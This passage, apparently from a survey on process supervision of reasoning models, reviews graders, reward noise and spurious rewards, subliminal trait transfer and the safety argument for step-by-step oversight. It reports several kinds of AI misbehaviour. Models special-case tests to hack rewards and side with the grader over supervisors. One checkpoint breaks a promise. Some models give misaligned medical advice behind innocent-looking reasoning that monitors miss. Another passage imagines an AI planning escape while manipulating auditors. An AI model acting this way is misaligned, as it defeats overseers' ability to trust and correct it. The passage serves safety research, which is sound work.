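Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which sampling and the judge agreed on the location of the first error. Training on the remaining data, about 40% of the total, worked as well on ProcessBench as training on the judge's labels. On a larger dataset, soft and any-success labels performed about equally before filtering, but any-success labels did much better afterward. The researchers attribute this to soft labels grading many valid steps below 1. Requiring more than one successful completion out of eight also made the graders worse. Approving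 a step after 3 successes in 8 is therefore reasonable on average, even though it fails for a false step that the model can repair.

The graders trained on filtered data, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model prompted to act as a judge, scored 87.9.

### Drifting toward the final answer

A grader that is good at checking steps can score poorly on a selection test. Zheng and colleagues found flawed steps in 3.5% of the solutions that reached the right answer on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and, as mentioned earlier, 51.8% on Omni-MATH. An accurate grader gives these solutions low scores, but the selection test counts them all as successes. Developers who tune their graders on this test therefore reward them for giving high scores to solutions with flawed steps.

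Zhang and colleagues measured how often graders caught a wrong step in solutions that reached the right answer. A grader trained on the public sampled labels caught 3.8% of these errors on average across the four sets of problems, and one trained on human labels caught 38.2%. The team's own two graders caught 53.9% and 58.1%. None of the seven graders from other developers caught more than 28%.

They also looked at which step got the lowest score, since it has the most influence on a solution's total. For four public graders, the lowest-scoring step was the last one in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually states the answer, so these graders were often scoring the answer rather than the reasoning. Sampled labels encourage this even without tuning, because a prediction of success is most certain once the answer is visible.

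A solution also has to be scored differently when its step scores are forecasts. If three valid steps have success estimates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, multiplying them gives 0.38, although the solution now has an estimated 90% chance of ending correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that graders trained on sampled labels selected better answers when they used only the last score. Graders trained on human or judge labels did better when the scores were multiplied or the lowest was used.

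Finding errors remained difficult in 2026. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports very low ProcessBench scores for a grader trained on automatically inferred step labels. A new training method improved on an ordinary supervised grader by 9.2%, but Zhang and colleagues' grader, which was trained on many more step labels, was the best overall.

Judge models also make mistakes. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four small or inexpensive models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, on a benchmark of faulty reasoning. The models identified the first bad step in 58% to 66% of cases. Giving them the correct answer did not consistently improve their scores, which then ranged from 59% to 67%. The benchmark counts redundant steps and missing conditions as faults, and these are harder to define than false statements. When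 the fault was a logically invalid step, the models found it 71% to 77% of the time without the answer.

### When the grader becomes the reward

Suppose a grader used in reinforcement learning reverses each grade at random with probability $e$. A correct step then earns $1-e$ on average and a wrong step earns $e$, so the gap between them is

$$(1-e) - e = 1 - 2e$$

With 20% of grades reversed, the gap between the average rewards for correct and incorrect steps shrinks from 1 to 0.6. It disappears only when half the grades are reversed. Correct steps still earn more on average, so training moves in the right direction, but more slowly. The number of attempts needed to detect the gap is roughly proportional to one over its square, so with the same amount of noise, detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many attempts.

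A trained grader's mistakes are rarely random in this sense, because it usually gives the same text the same grade every time. Suppose it wrongly approves any step that skips a calculation and claims the result "by symmetry". If 1% of the model's steps are like this and the grader is right about all the others, it is 99% accurate. But the false steps always get a grade of 1, while the others average, say, 0.7. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the false steps by $e^{0.3}$, where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms, they make up about 48% of all steps after 15 rounds, and the grader's accuracy falls to about 52% even though the grader itself hasn't changed.

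Wrongly rejecting a valid step usually does less damage than approving a flawed one, because the model can often solve the problem another way. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that false approvals lowered agents' final scores more than false rejections did when the rewards came from a model that interprets images and text. Applying this to mathematical reasoning is an extrapolation, but the mechanism is the same.

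Models don't always learn to exploit a reward model's errors, at least when training is limited. Uesato and colleagues used their process reward model to choose the best of 96 candidate steps at each point, then trained the model on the resulting solutions. Human raters found flawed steps in 3.8% of the solutions with right answers, about the same as the 3.5% when the reward model was used only for selection. However, training lasted only five rounds, and longer training gives a model more opportunity to learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

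### Rewarding progress toward the answer

Using sampled labels as rewards causes problems even if the estimates are perfect. If the reward for each step is its chance of success, a solution can get a higher total just by having more steps. Ten steps at 0.9 each total 9, while a direct two-step solution with rewards of 0.9 and 1 totals 1.9.

Rewarding only the change from the previous step's score, as in Xiao and Zhu's textbook, removes this incentive. Let $V_t$ be the chance of success after step $t$. Over a solution with $T$ steps, the rewards add up to

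$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_t - V_{t-1}) = V_T - V_0$$

where $V_T$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This change is called the advantage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the advantage works as a step reward whichever model writes the completions, because maximizing it also maximizes the final reward. They also proved that rewarding the chance of success itself can lead to a worse model.

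Under this formula, a solution with a false step can earn the same total reward as a flawless one. Suppose a model starts with an 80% chance of solving the pens problem. A false step lowers this to 37.5%, and a later correction raises it to 100%. The rewards are −0.425 and +0.625, for a total of 0.2. A flawless solution also earns 0.2, because the intermediate values cancel out. Penalizing the false step can make learning faster, but the total depends only on the answer. A developer who wants valid steps for their own sake needs labels that measure validity.

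### When outcome rewards are enough

Jia and colleagues' main theorem is about how much information is lost when a learner sees only the total reward for each solution. The learner first looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals. If one step appears in many solutions with different companions, comparing the totals shows how much that step contributes. The learner then uses the estimated step rewards in any ordinary algorithm. For a new policy, meaning a new way of choosing steps, the error in its estimated reward is at most on the order of

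$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ the number of solutions, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, for any pair of situation and step, between how often the pair occurs under the new policy and how often it occurs in the training data.

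For a fixed error, the number of solutions needed grows as $H^3 C$. That is a lot of data, but much less than the obvious analysis would require. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps, it is about a million times as likely to produce the whole solution. The theorem's bound avoids this factor of a million as long as different solutions pass through the same situations.

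Language models often don't meet that condition. If the situation is the entire text so far, two solutions with different openings never share a situation afterward, and $C$ can be as large as the ratio for whole solutions. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of token-level training. The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the true step rewards, so it can't recover a preference for valid steps if the outcome doesn't reflect that preference.

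Within those limits, Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of process supervision probably comes from imperfect algorithms rather than a lack of information in the outcomes. This is consistent with the theory of demonstrated steps, in which traces can save a great many examples, because a student trained on answers alone in that theory never sees the steps. The learner that Jia and colleagues study sees every step and lacks only the grades. Lightman and colleagues' result is also compatible with the theorem, because a method can be better at every practical dataset size without having an exponential advantage.

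### Gains from meaningless rewards

A rise in accuracy after reinforcement learning with step grades doesn't show that the grades were informative. Experiments with deliberately bad outcome rewards show why. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on 500 problems from MATH.

| Reward given for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
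| A right answer | 29.1 |
| Matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. But in other model families, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved only with informative rewards, and OLMo2-7B improved only with rewards for right answers.

*Spurious Rewards* explains the effect through clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping never limits its rise but still limits its fall. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping blocks some of those pushes in a way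 that favors what the model already does.

This raises accuracy only if the model already has a good habit to amplify. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code, even when it cannot run it. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, meaningless rewards raised the share of answers that used code from about 65% to over 90%, and accuracy rose along with it.

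Others suspect contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers, and identifies layers that seem to control the switch. The analysis counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. This assumes part of the conclusion, since a model could also start getting such questions right by reasoning better.

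*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) tested random rewards on training data that its researchers believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen, because the datasets are absent from the model's published list of sources. They found that clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its choices. But the model may still have memorized test problems, so contamination could explain part of the original gain.

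Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, tested the untrained model under poor conditions, which lowered its starting score and exaggerated the improvement. They recommend comparing trained models with what an untrained model can achieve given a few worked examples in the prompt. A higher starting score would reduce all the gains by the same amount, so random rewards would look less beneficial, but correct rewards would still be 7.7 points ahead of them.

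These explanations are compatible, and in all of them the gain comes from the model, not the reward. Similarly, a process reward model that can't tell valid steps from false ones might still raise accuracy by strengthening a habit such as writing code or checking results. A control with random step grades would reveal this, especially if it were run on several model families. It would not show what happens when a trained grader makes systematic errors, because random grades contain no pattern for the model to exploit.

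### Learning to side with the grader

During training, a model may learn a grader's particular weaknesses, but it may also learn the more general strategy of finding out what the grader wants and providing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, a model that wants the grader's approval will behave the same way as one that wants to do what its developers intend.

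The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and memos in which the grader prefers some feature $f$ and another party, such as users or the company's leaders, prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in how often the two copies produce $f$:

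$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

If the first copy uses $f$ in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the model favors the grader by 50 percentage points. Most of the features were coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither option was better.

The method was tested on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified every time whom the model was trained to please. On three other tests, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader, perhaps because the model it was trained from already did.

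They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that developed OpenAI o3's capabilities without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more, while preferences among the other parties changed little. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a clear rise on two of the four main tests and mixed evidence on the other two.

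In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task. The documents therefore changed its behavior mainly by making it honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports.

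They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat for reward. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this training raised the average gap in favor of the grader from 33 to 86 points on one coding feature. In Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat to a lesser degree, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points.

Højmark and colleagues suspect that rewarding outcomes is the main cause, but they did not test a model trained on step grades. Uesato and colleagues argue that process supervision removes the incentive to influence later grades, such as by manipulating a user into giving better ratings, if the grader judges each action by itself. But a model can still gain by writing steps that only look correct to the grader, and it will be better at writing them if it has learned to predict the grader's judgment.

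## Errors and traits that flawed steps pass on

A student model can pick up habits from a teacher's steps that don't show in its test scores, just as a model can learn to side with its grader without losing accuracy. The school mathematics students, for example, learned to pad their solutions. But imitation doesn't pass on every flaw, since students trained on wrong answers did not memorize them.

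### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a teacher model's traits from data unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the design. The researchers give a teacher a trait, for example with a prompt telling it that it loves owls. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and a filter removes anything that might refer to the trait. A student that starts as the same model trains on the filtered numbers, without the owl prompt, and then answers questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" A control student trains on numbers from a teacher with no such prompt.

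Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that when GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the student named the teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control student. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code. Training on numbers from a misaligned teacher, one that gave malicious answers, made the student more likely to give harmful answers.

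Analytics Vidhya's *Subliminal Learning* describes the version closest to process supervision. Misaligned teachers solved mathematics problems step by step, and the researchers kept only reasoning traces with a correct answer and steps that a judge model considered aligned. Students trained on these traces still recommended violence and crime in unrelated conversations. Students trained on similar traces from aligned teachers did not, according to IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*. Checking both the answers and the steps therefore failed to remove the trait.

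Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filters missed something, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. Cloud replies that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which trait they came from. Van der Weijden and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from a control teacher's. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A hidden reference to pandas is therefore unlikely, though a more powerful classifier might find a pattern that this one missed.

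### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains how unrelated data could carry a trait. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that teacher and student start from, and $\theta_0 + \delta$ the teacher's parameters once it has the trait. Let $J$ be the matrix of how strongly each output on some input responds to each parameter. If $\delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. A student that takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference changes its parameters by

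$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,J^\top J\,\delta$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. To see whether this moves the student toward the teacher, multiply it by $\delta$:

$$\delta^\top \Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. If the teacher got its trait from a small gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

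Suppose the numbers a model writes depend on $p + 2q$, where $p$ and $q$ are two of its parameters, and its preference for owls depends on $p$ alone. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises $p$ by 0.1, which also raises its numbers by 0.1. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, training a student to copy those numbers raises its $p$ by 0.01 and its $q$ by 0.02, so its preference for owls increases slightly. If the student were a different model whose numbers depended on $2q - p$, copying the same numbers would lower $p$ and weaken its preference for owls.

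A shared starting point matters because it gives teacher and student the same accidental links between numbers and owls. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a small image classifier. The teacher learns to recognize handwritten digits and has some extra outputs that are not trained. The student sees only random noise and learns to match the teacher's extra outputs. It then recognizes digits much better than chance, although it has never seen a digit or a label. This works only when teacher and student start with the same parameters.

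The theorem guarantees less than the experiments seem to show. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the first step near the shared starting point, and that later steps need not stay aligned with the trait. The theorem also sets no minimum size for the effect. In the owl experiments, the trait came from a prompt, so the teacher and student had the same parameters. The argument applies there only if the prompt has much the same effect as a small change in parameters.

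### Where subliminal learning fails

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, but found it weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. In one extreme case, Qwen named Donald Trump in 78% of its answers after training on data from a teacher prompted to favor him, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on data from teachers prompted to favor those animals.

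Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on how the student is trained. LoRA is a common shortcut that leaves a model's parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Transfer was strongest when this set was medium-sized, and it vanished when they trained all the parameters. Transfer also depended on context. In one setting, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when they removed it. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1. The fine-tuning procedure for GPT-4.1 is not public, so it is unclear whether the original result has the same limits.

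A trait passed on through reasoning traces may also depend on context, appearing mainly when the student is reasoning. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, passed on animal preferences through traces for school mathematics and common-sense questions. The students showed little of the preference when asked directly and more when the question also prompted them to reason.

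The signal that carries a trait can also be fragile in the data. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys it. But the trait can still transfer if the model that has it writes the paraphrases. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found strong transfer through faithful paraphrases for two of five animal preferences, weak transfer for two and none for the fifth.

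A model's grades can pass on its traits, just as its text can. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), student models acquired a judge model's preference through its scores on unrelated material. Transfer disappeared when the researchers removed only the difference in reward between judges. They tested 48 combinations of student, judge, material and trait, but could not establish transfer in every one.

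### Correct programs written for the wrong reasons

Traces can also pass on a habit through content that anyone can read. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, used programming problems with several test cases, one of them wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, so the only way to pass them all is to write a program that recognizes that test's input and returns the expected wrong output. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task.

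The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and warned that it would get no reward if it failed. It special-cased 28% of its programs. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks with a judge model and by hand. This left 146 examples, each with a reasoning trace and a program.

The filter checked the programs but not the reasoning. The model mentioned test cases in half of the traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one trace, the model had to write a program that returned the smallest of three numbers, and it noticed that a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. It considered adding a condition to get around the error, then wrote the correct program.

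Training on the 146 examples made GPT-4o-mini hack less when the training prompts kept the original instructions, but significantly more than before when the instructions were removed, even on new problems of exactly the same kind. Without the instructions, it hacked nearly as often as a model trained only on hacks with the instructions in place.

The instructions acted as privileged information, available when the traces were written but not when the student was trained on them. A student that saw the instructions could use them to predict the traces' focus on tests, but a student without them can predict the traces only by becoming more focused on tests itself. Penaloza and colleagues used a similar setup to pass on useful task information, but here it passed on an unwanted habit.

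To check whether this was subliminal learning, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. GPT-4o hacked more after training without the instructions, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. But every model hacked more after training without the instructions than after training with them. Since the effect appeared in different models, readable content probably explains at least part of it. They did not train a student on the programs alone, which would have shown whether the habit came from the traces. They also tested only this task and a multiple-choice version of it.

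In a later project, Azarbal and co-authors reversed the method. They generated answers under prompts that discourage misbehavior, then trained the model to give those answers under more permissive prompts, so that it would behave well even when a prompt allowed it to misbehave.

### Harmful advice and innocent-looking reasoning

Fine-tuning a model on bad answers in one subject can make it behave badly in others, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Researchers first demonstrated this in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. James Chua and colleagues extended this to reasoning models the same year in *Thought Crime*. They turned off Qwen3-32B's reasoning while they trained it to give medical advice that was harmful in ways a reader could easily miss, and turned the reasoning back on for the tests.

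About 42% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0–9% for a model with 8 billion parameters, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). The traces often did little to reveal the problem. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reports that the reasoning before a misaligned answer often read as a harmless justification, and a model monitoring the traces did not flag it. In *bert is only very slightly better than regex as a cot*, text classifiers that read traces from the medical model did little better than chance, largely by recognizing topics on which misaligned answers were more common.

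The training data contained no reasoning, so this experiment shows that bad answers affect later reasoning, not that models copy bad steps. Chua and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned model with its reasoning off. Kaplan ran that test on versions of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, each trained on 6,000 medical answers with a different share of harmful ones. One test measured how often the model declined money, access or power beyond what its task required. The table shows the change in that rate, in percentage points, relative to a model trained only on correct advice, and how often each model gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

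| Harmful share of training data | Declining excess power, reasoning on | Declining excess power, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

The model trained on 75% harmful advice looked normal when it reasoned first and clearly misaligned when it didn't. Kaplan found little sign that it reached a bad conclusion in its reasoning and then hid it, since misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in under 2% of cases. In the model trained on 100% harmful advice, the opposite was more common, with acceptable reasoning leading to a misaligned answer in 22 of 335 cases. This check is rough, because Kaplan had validated the grading model only on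 answers.

One explanation is that training on direct answers mostly changes direct answers. Kaplan suggests fine-tuning on the same advice with reasoning included to see whether the protection disappears. Other work on misalignment and reasoning has mixed results. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that introducing certain reasoning patterns can cause misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that adding reasoning traces to one dishonest training set reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

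Attempts to replicate emergent misalignment have had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, but of the 12 open models they tested, only two became misaligned in both training runs, and those two each had over 200 billion parameters. The misalignment usually appeared after the model had nearly mastered the task, so stopping training early could often prevent it. However, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found misalignment in all four of its models after training on each of three datasets, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. The type of data may explain some of the difference, since Chua and colleagues found no misalignment when they trained Qwen3-32B on insecure code.

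### Which flaws average out

A scattered error differs from one example to the next, while a consistent flaw pushes the student in the same direction each time. Suppose each example moves some of the student's parameters by a consistent amount $a$ and also by a random amount of typical size $s$. If the random moves are independent, then after $n$ examples the totals are roughly

$$\text{consistent: } n a \qquad\qquad \text{random: } s\sqrt{n}$$

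With $a = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, the consistent and random parts are equal after 100 examples. After 10,000, the consistent part is ten times as large. The effect of a teacher's faint preference for certain numbers could therefore outgrow that of much larger but random arithmetic slips. This is only a rough guide, because real training steps aren't independent and their effects don't simply add up.

Egan and colleagues tested a similar idea on whole datasets. They measured how inconsistently a set of fine-tuning runs moves a model in direction $v$ as

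$$\rho(v) = \frac{\text{variance of the movement along } v}{(\text{average movement along } v)^2}$$

Similar movements, such as 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, give a value below 0.01, while uneven ones, such as 0, 1 and 5, give about 1.2. The teacher's trait should have a low value because it influences every dataset, while a skill such as summarizing news should have a high value because only some datasets require it. The researchers fine-tuned a model in ten runs, each on a different kind of data from the same teacher, and used nine of the runs to estimate the most consistent direction. Removing that direction from the tenth run suppressed the animal preference with almost no effect on the task.

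This result supports the idea that a transferred trait is consistent across datasets. But the researchers gave the teacher the same prompt for every dataset, which built in the consistency, and they did not test what happens without it. Applying the result to single examples or reasoning steps is an inference.

If consistency matters, a flaw might survive in a small share of the data as long as it always comes with the same cue. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. When they changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The harmless recipes did not remove the flaw because none of them were for fish.

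Whether other examples contradict an error may therefore matter as much as how often the error appears. Many other examples contradict a scattered arithmetic slip. In the reward hacking experiment, only about a third of the traces contained a stated intention to pass the tests, but the rest contained no argument against doing so. This would explain why a habit present in a minority of traces spread while scattered wrong digits did not, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

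The effects of training on wrong mathematics are harder to explain. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately incorrect answers in several subjects, including mathematics, and every set made the model broadly misaligned. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. Yet Yu and colleagues' student models became better at mathematics after training only on wrong answers. The answers in both datasets were always wrong, so how consistently they were wrong can't explain the difference.

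A plausible explanation is that Yu and colleagues' teacher was trying to solve the problems. Its students could predict most of its steps by reasoning well, whereas the best way to predict deliberately wrong answers may be to become a model that misleads people. The two studies also measured different things, as Yu and colleagues tested accuracy but not misalignment and could have missed other changes in their students. A direct comparison would train students on honest and deliberate errors on the same problems, vary whether each kind is scattered or consistent, and test the students' accuracy and their behavior on unrelated questions.

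## What this means for overseeing reasoning step by step

Process supervision appeals to AI safety researchers because it seems to let them approve how a model reasons as well as what it concludes. That works only if the model learns the reasoning they approved. Yet some student models became more accurate after training on steps from the wrong problem, and others acquired harmful traits from steps that a judge model had approved.

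### The argument and its premises

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun gave an influential version of the safety argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), an essay for the research nonprofit Ought. In a process-based system, developers break a task into understandable parts and supervise the reasoning steps directly. The main part of the essay, *The spectrum* (2022), uses the James Webb Space Telescope as an example. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, rather than because they had seen similar telescopes succeed.

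Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to prefer supervising the process rather than outcomes. Some important tasks, such as predicting a policy's effects over several decades, produce no results in time to train on. Results can also mislead, because any practical measure of success fails to separate what seems good from what is good. A sufficiently capable system may find it easier to tamper with the measurement than to do the work, and outcome-based training would reward the tampering. Lightman and colleagues argued similarly that process supervision of language models rewards a chain of thought that humans endorse.

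For a model that writes out its reasoning, the argument needs three premises:

- Overseers can tell good steps from bad ones.
- Training makes the model follow the kind of steps they approve.
- The written steps reflect what produces the answer.

The essay itself gives a reason to doubt the last premise. MuZero, a program that plays chess and Go, has a component that looks like a model of how the game changes from move to move. But training adjusts all of MuZero's components together to earn more reward, so this one has to be useful to the others but need not represent the game in a way people can interpret. Similarly, when training rewards the answers that follow reasoning traces, the traces have to help produce those answers but need not be interpretable. Ought also points out that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training sets their internal values by what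 makes the whole network work. Supervising the steps therefore covers only the text, not the computation behind each step.

### Which premises the evidence weakens

Experiments with flawed steps put pressure on all three premises.

| Evidence | Premise it weakens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Graders miss many errors in solutions with right answers | Overseers can judge steps | They approve flawed steps along with sound ones |
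| Some students trained on swapped traces match those trained on correct ones | Training makes the model follow approved steps | Accuracy can rise when the steps offer no method for the problem |
| Students trained only on valid traces write invalid ones on harder problems | Training makes the model follow approved steps | The approved reasoning does not fully extend to unfamiliar problems |
| Students trained on noisy steps learn to answer without them | Written steps reflect what produces the answer | Changing a step no longer changes the answer |
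| Some models compute intermediate results while writing filler | Written steps reflect what produces the answer | The text contains no record of the computation |

Wrong-answer traces do less damage to the argument, because a student may learn sound reasoning from their correct steps.

Acquired traits don't fit in the table because a student can pick them up even when all three premises hold. An overseer may judge every step correctly, and the student may learn to write such steps and rely on them, but still pick up a trait from patterns in the steps that the overseer can't see. The safety argument therefore depends on a fourth premise, that approved steps transmit only what an overseer can read in them.

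Higher accuracy after process supervision does not show that a model has adopted the approved reasoning. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that it has. If accuracy would rise 90% of the time with adoption and 80% of the time without it, a rise should increase the developer's estimate only to about 53%. A better test is one the model would usually fail if it had not adopted the reasoning. If the model's steps on unfamiliar problems would be valid 90% of the time with adoption and 10% of the time without it, finding valid steps should raise the estimate from 50% to 90%.

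This conclusion may not hold for frontier models trained by reinforcement learning, because most of the experiments trained small models to imitate traces, often on artificial tasks. Models also did learn something from correct steps. In school mathematics, student models trained on correct steps did far better on long problems than those trained on swapped traces, and Uesato and colleagues found fewer flawed steps after process supervision than after outcome supervision.

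An invalid trace also doesn't prove that no sound reasoning took place. Puduppully and colleagues note that their checker compares the text with the problem, so its results can't show whether the model computed the answer properly by another route. The model could also have written a valid trace without using it. They recommend treating traces as observations of a model's behavior and testing claims about its reasoning by changing something and observing the effect.

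### A plan and a hope

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had objected to the argument on different grounds. He imagined an AI working on a cheaper lidar sensor for cars. The AI thinks for a while, prints a proposed step, carries it out, and repeats. People audit a random sample of the printouts, and training uses their verdicts. Developers know how to do this auditing, but they can only hope that the printouts describe everything important the AI is doing. The AI might spend its thinking time planning an escape, then print something designed to manipulate the auditor. Byrnes complained that the term "process-based" covers both the auditing and the hope, which makes the hope seem more secure than it is.

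Step-by-step oversight can fail even when the model isn't scheming. Student models trained on swapped maze traces wrote out a search through one maze and then solved a different one, because their training data had paired the two.

One reply, from Ought's essay, is to limit the unsupervised computation a model can do between readable steps, so that it has little room to hide knowledge or plans. Byrnes agrees that a tight limit would remove his worry about hidden schemes, but doubts that an AI under such a limit could do much useful work.

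Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, defended a version that does not rely on the printouts being complete. The AI may think unobserved for hours, as long as it can't reach the internet or people during that time. Overseers then judge the step it proposes before anyone acts on it, and training uses only that judgment, so the AI isn't rewarded if the step later brings it money or influence. After a long exchange, Byrnes accepted that this solves part of the problem, because training would no longer reinforce power-seeking that happened to succeed.

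### Approval without consequences

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this idea in 2025 as MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the rewards that come after it. With $r_k$ as the reward at step $k$ of a task with $T$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

$$r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's approval $v_t$:

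$$r_t + v_t$$

The optimization is myopic because nothing that happens after step $t$ affects that step's credit. The overseer still considers where the step is likely to lead when deciding whether to approve it, so the approval is non-myopic. This forecast has to come from the overseer's own judgment because sampled step labels would bring later outcomes back into the reward.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, receiving a reward of 1 if the program passes. With strict tests it passes 60% of the time, and with trivial tests it always passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the trivial tests an advantage of 0.4 over the strict ones, so the model learns to write tests that are easier to pass. Under MONA, the program's success has no effect on the credit for the tests. If the overseer scores strict tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.3, training favors the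 strict tests.

A mistaken approval can undo this protection. If the trivial tests look thorough and the overseer gives them 0.95, training favors them again, by 0.05. Later results can't correct the mistake because they don't count. But the model has no incentive to use one step to set up a reward at another, so the mistake reinforces the approved step without rewarding a longer scheme built on it. The overseer can also mistakenly reject a useful step they don't understand, which then earns little credit even if it would have worked.

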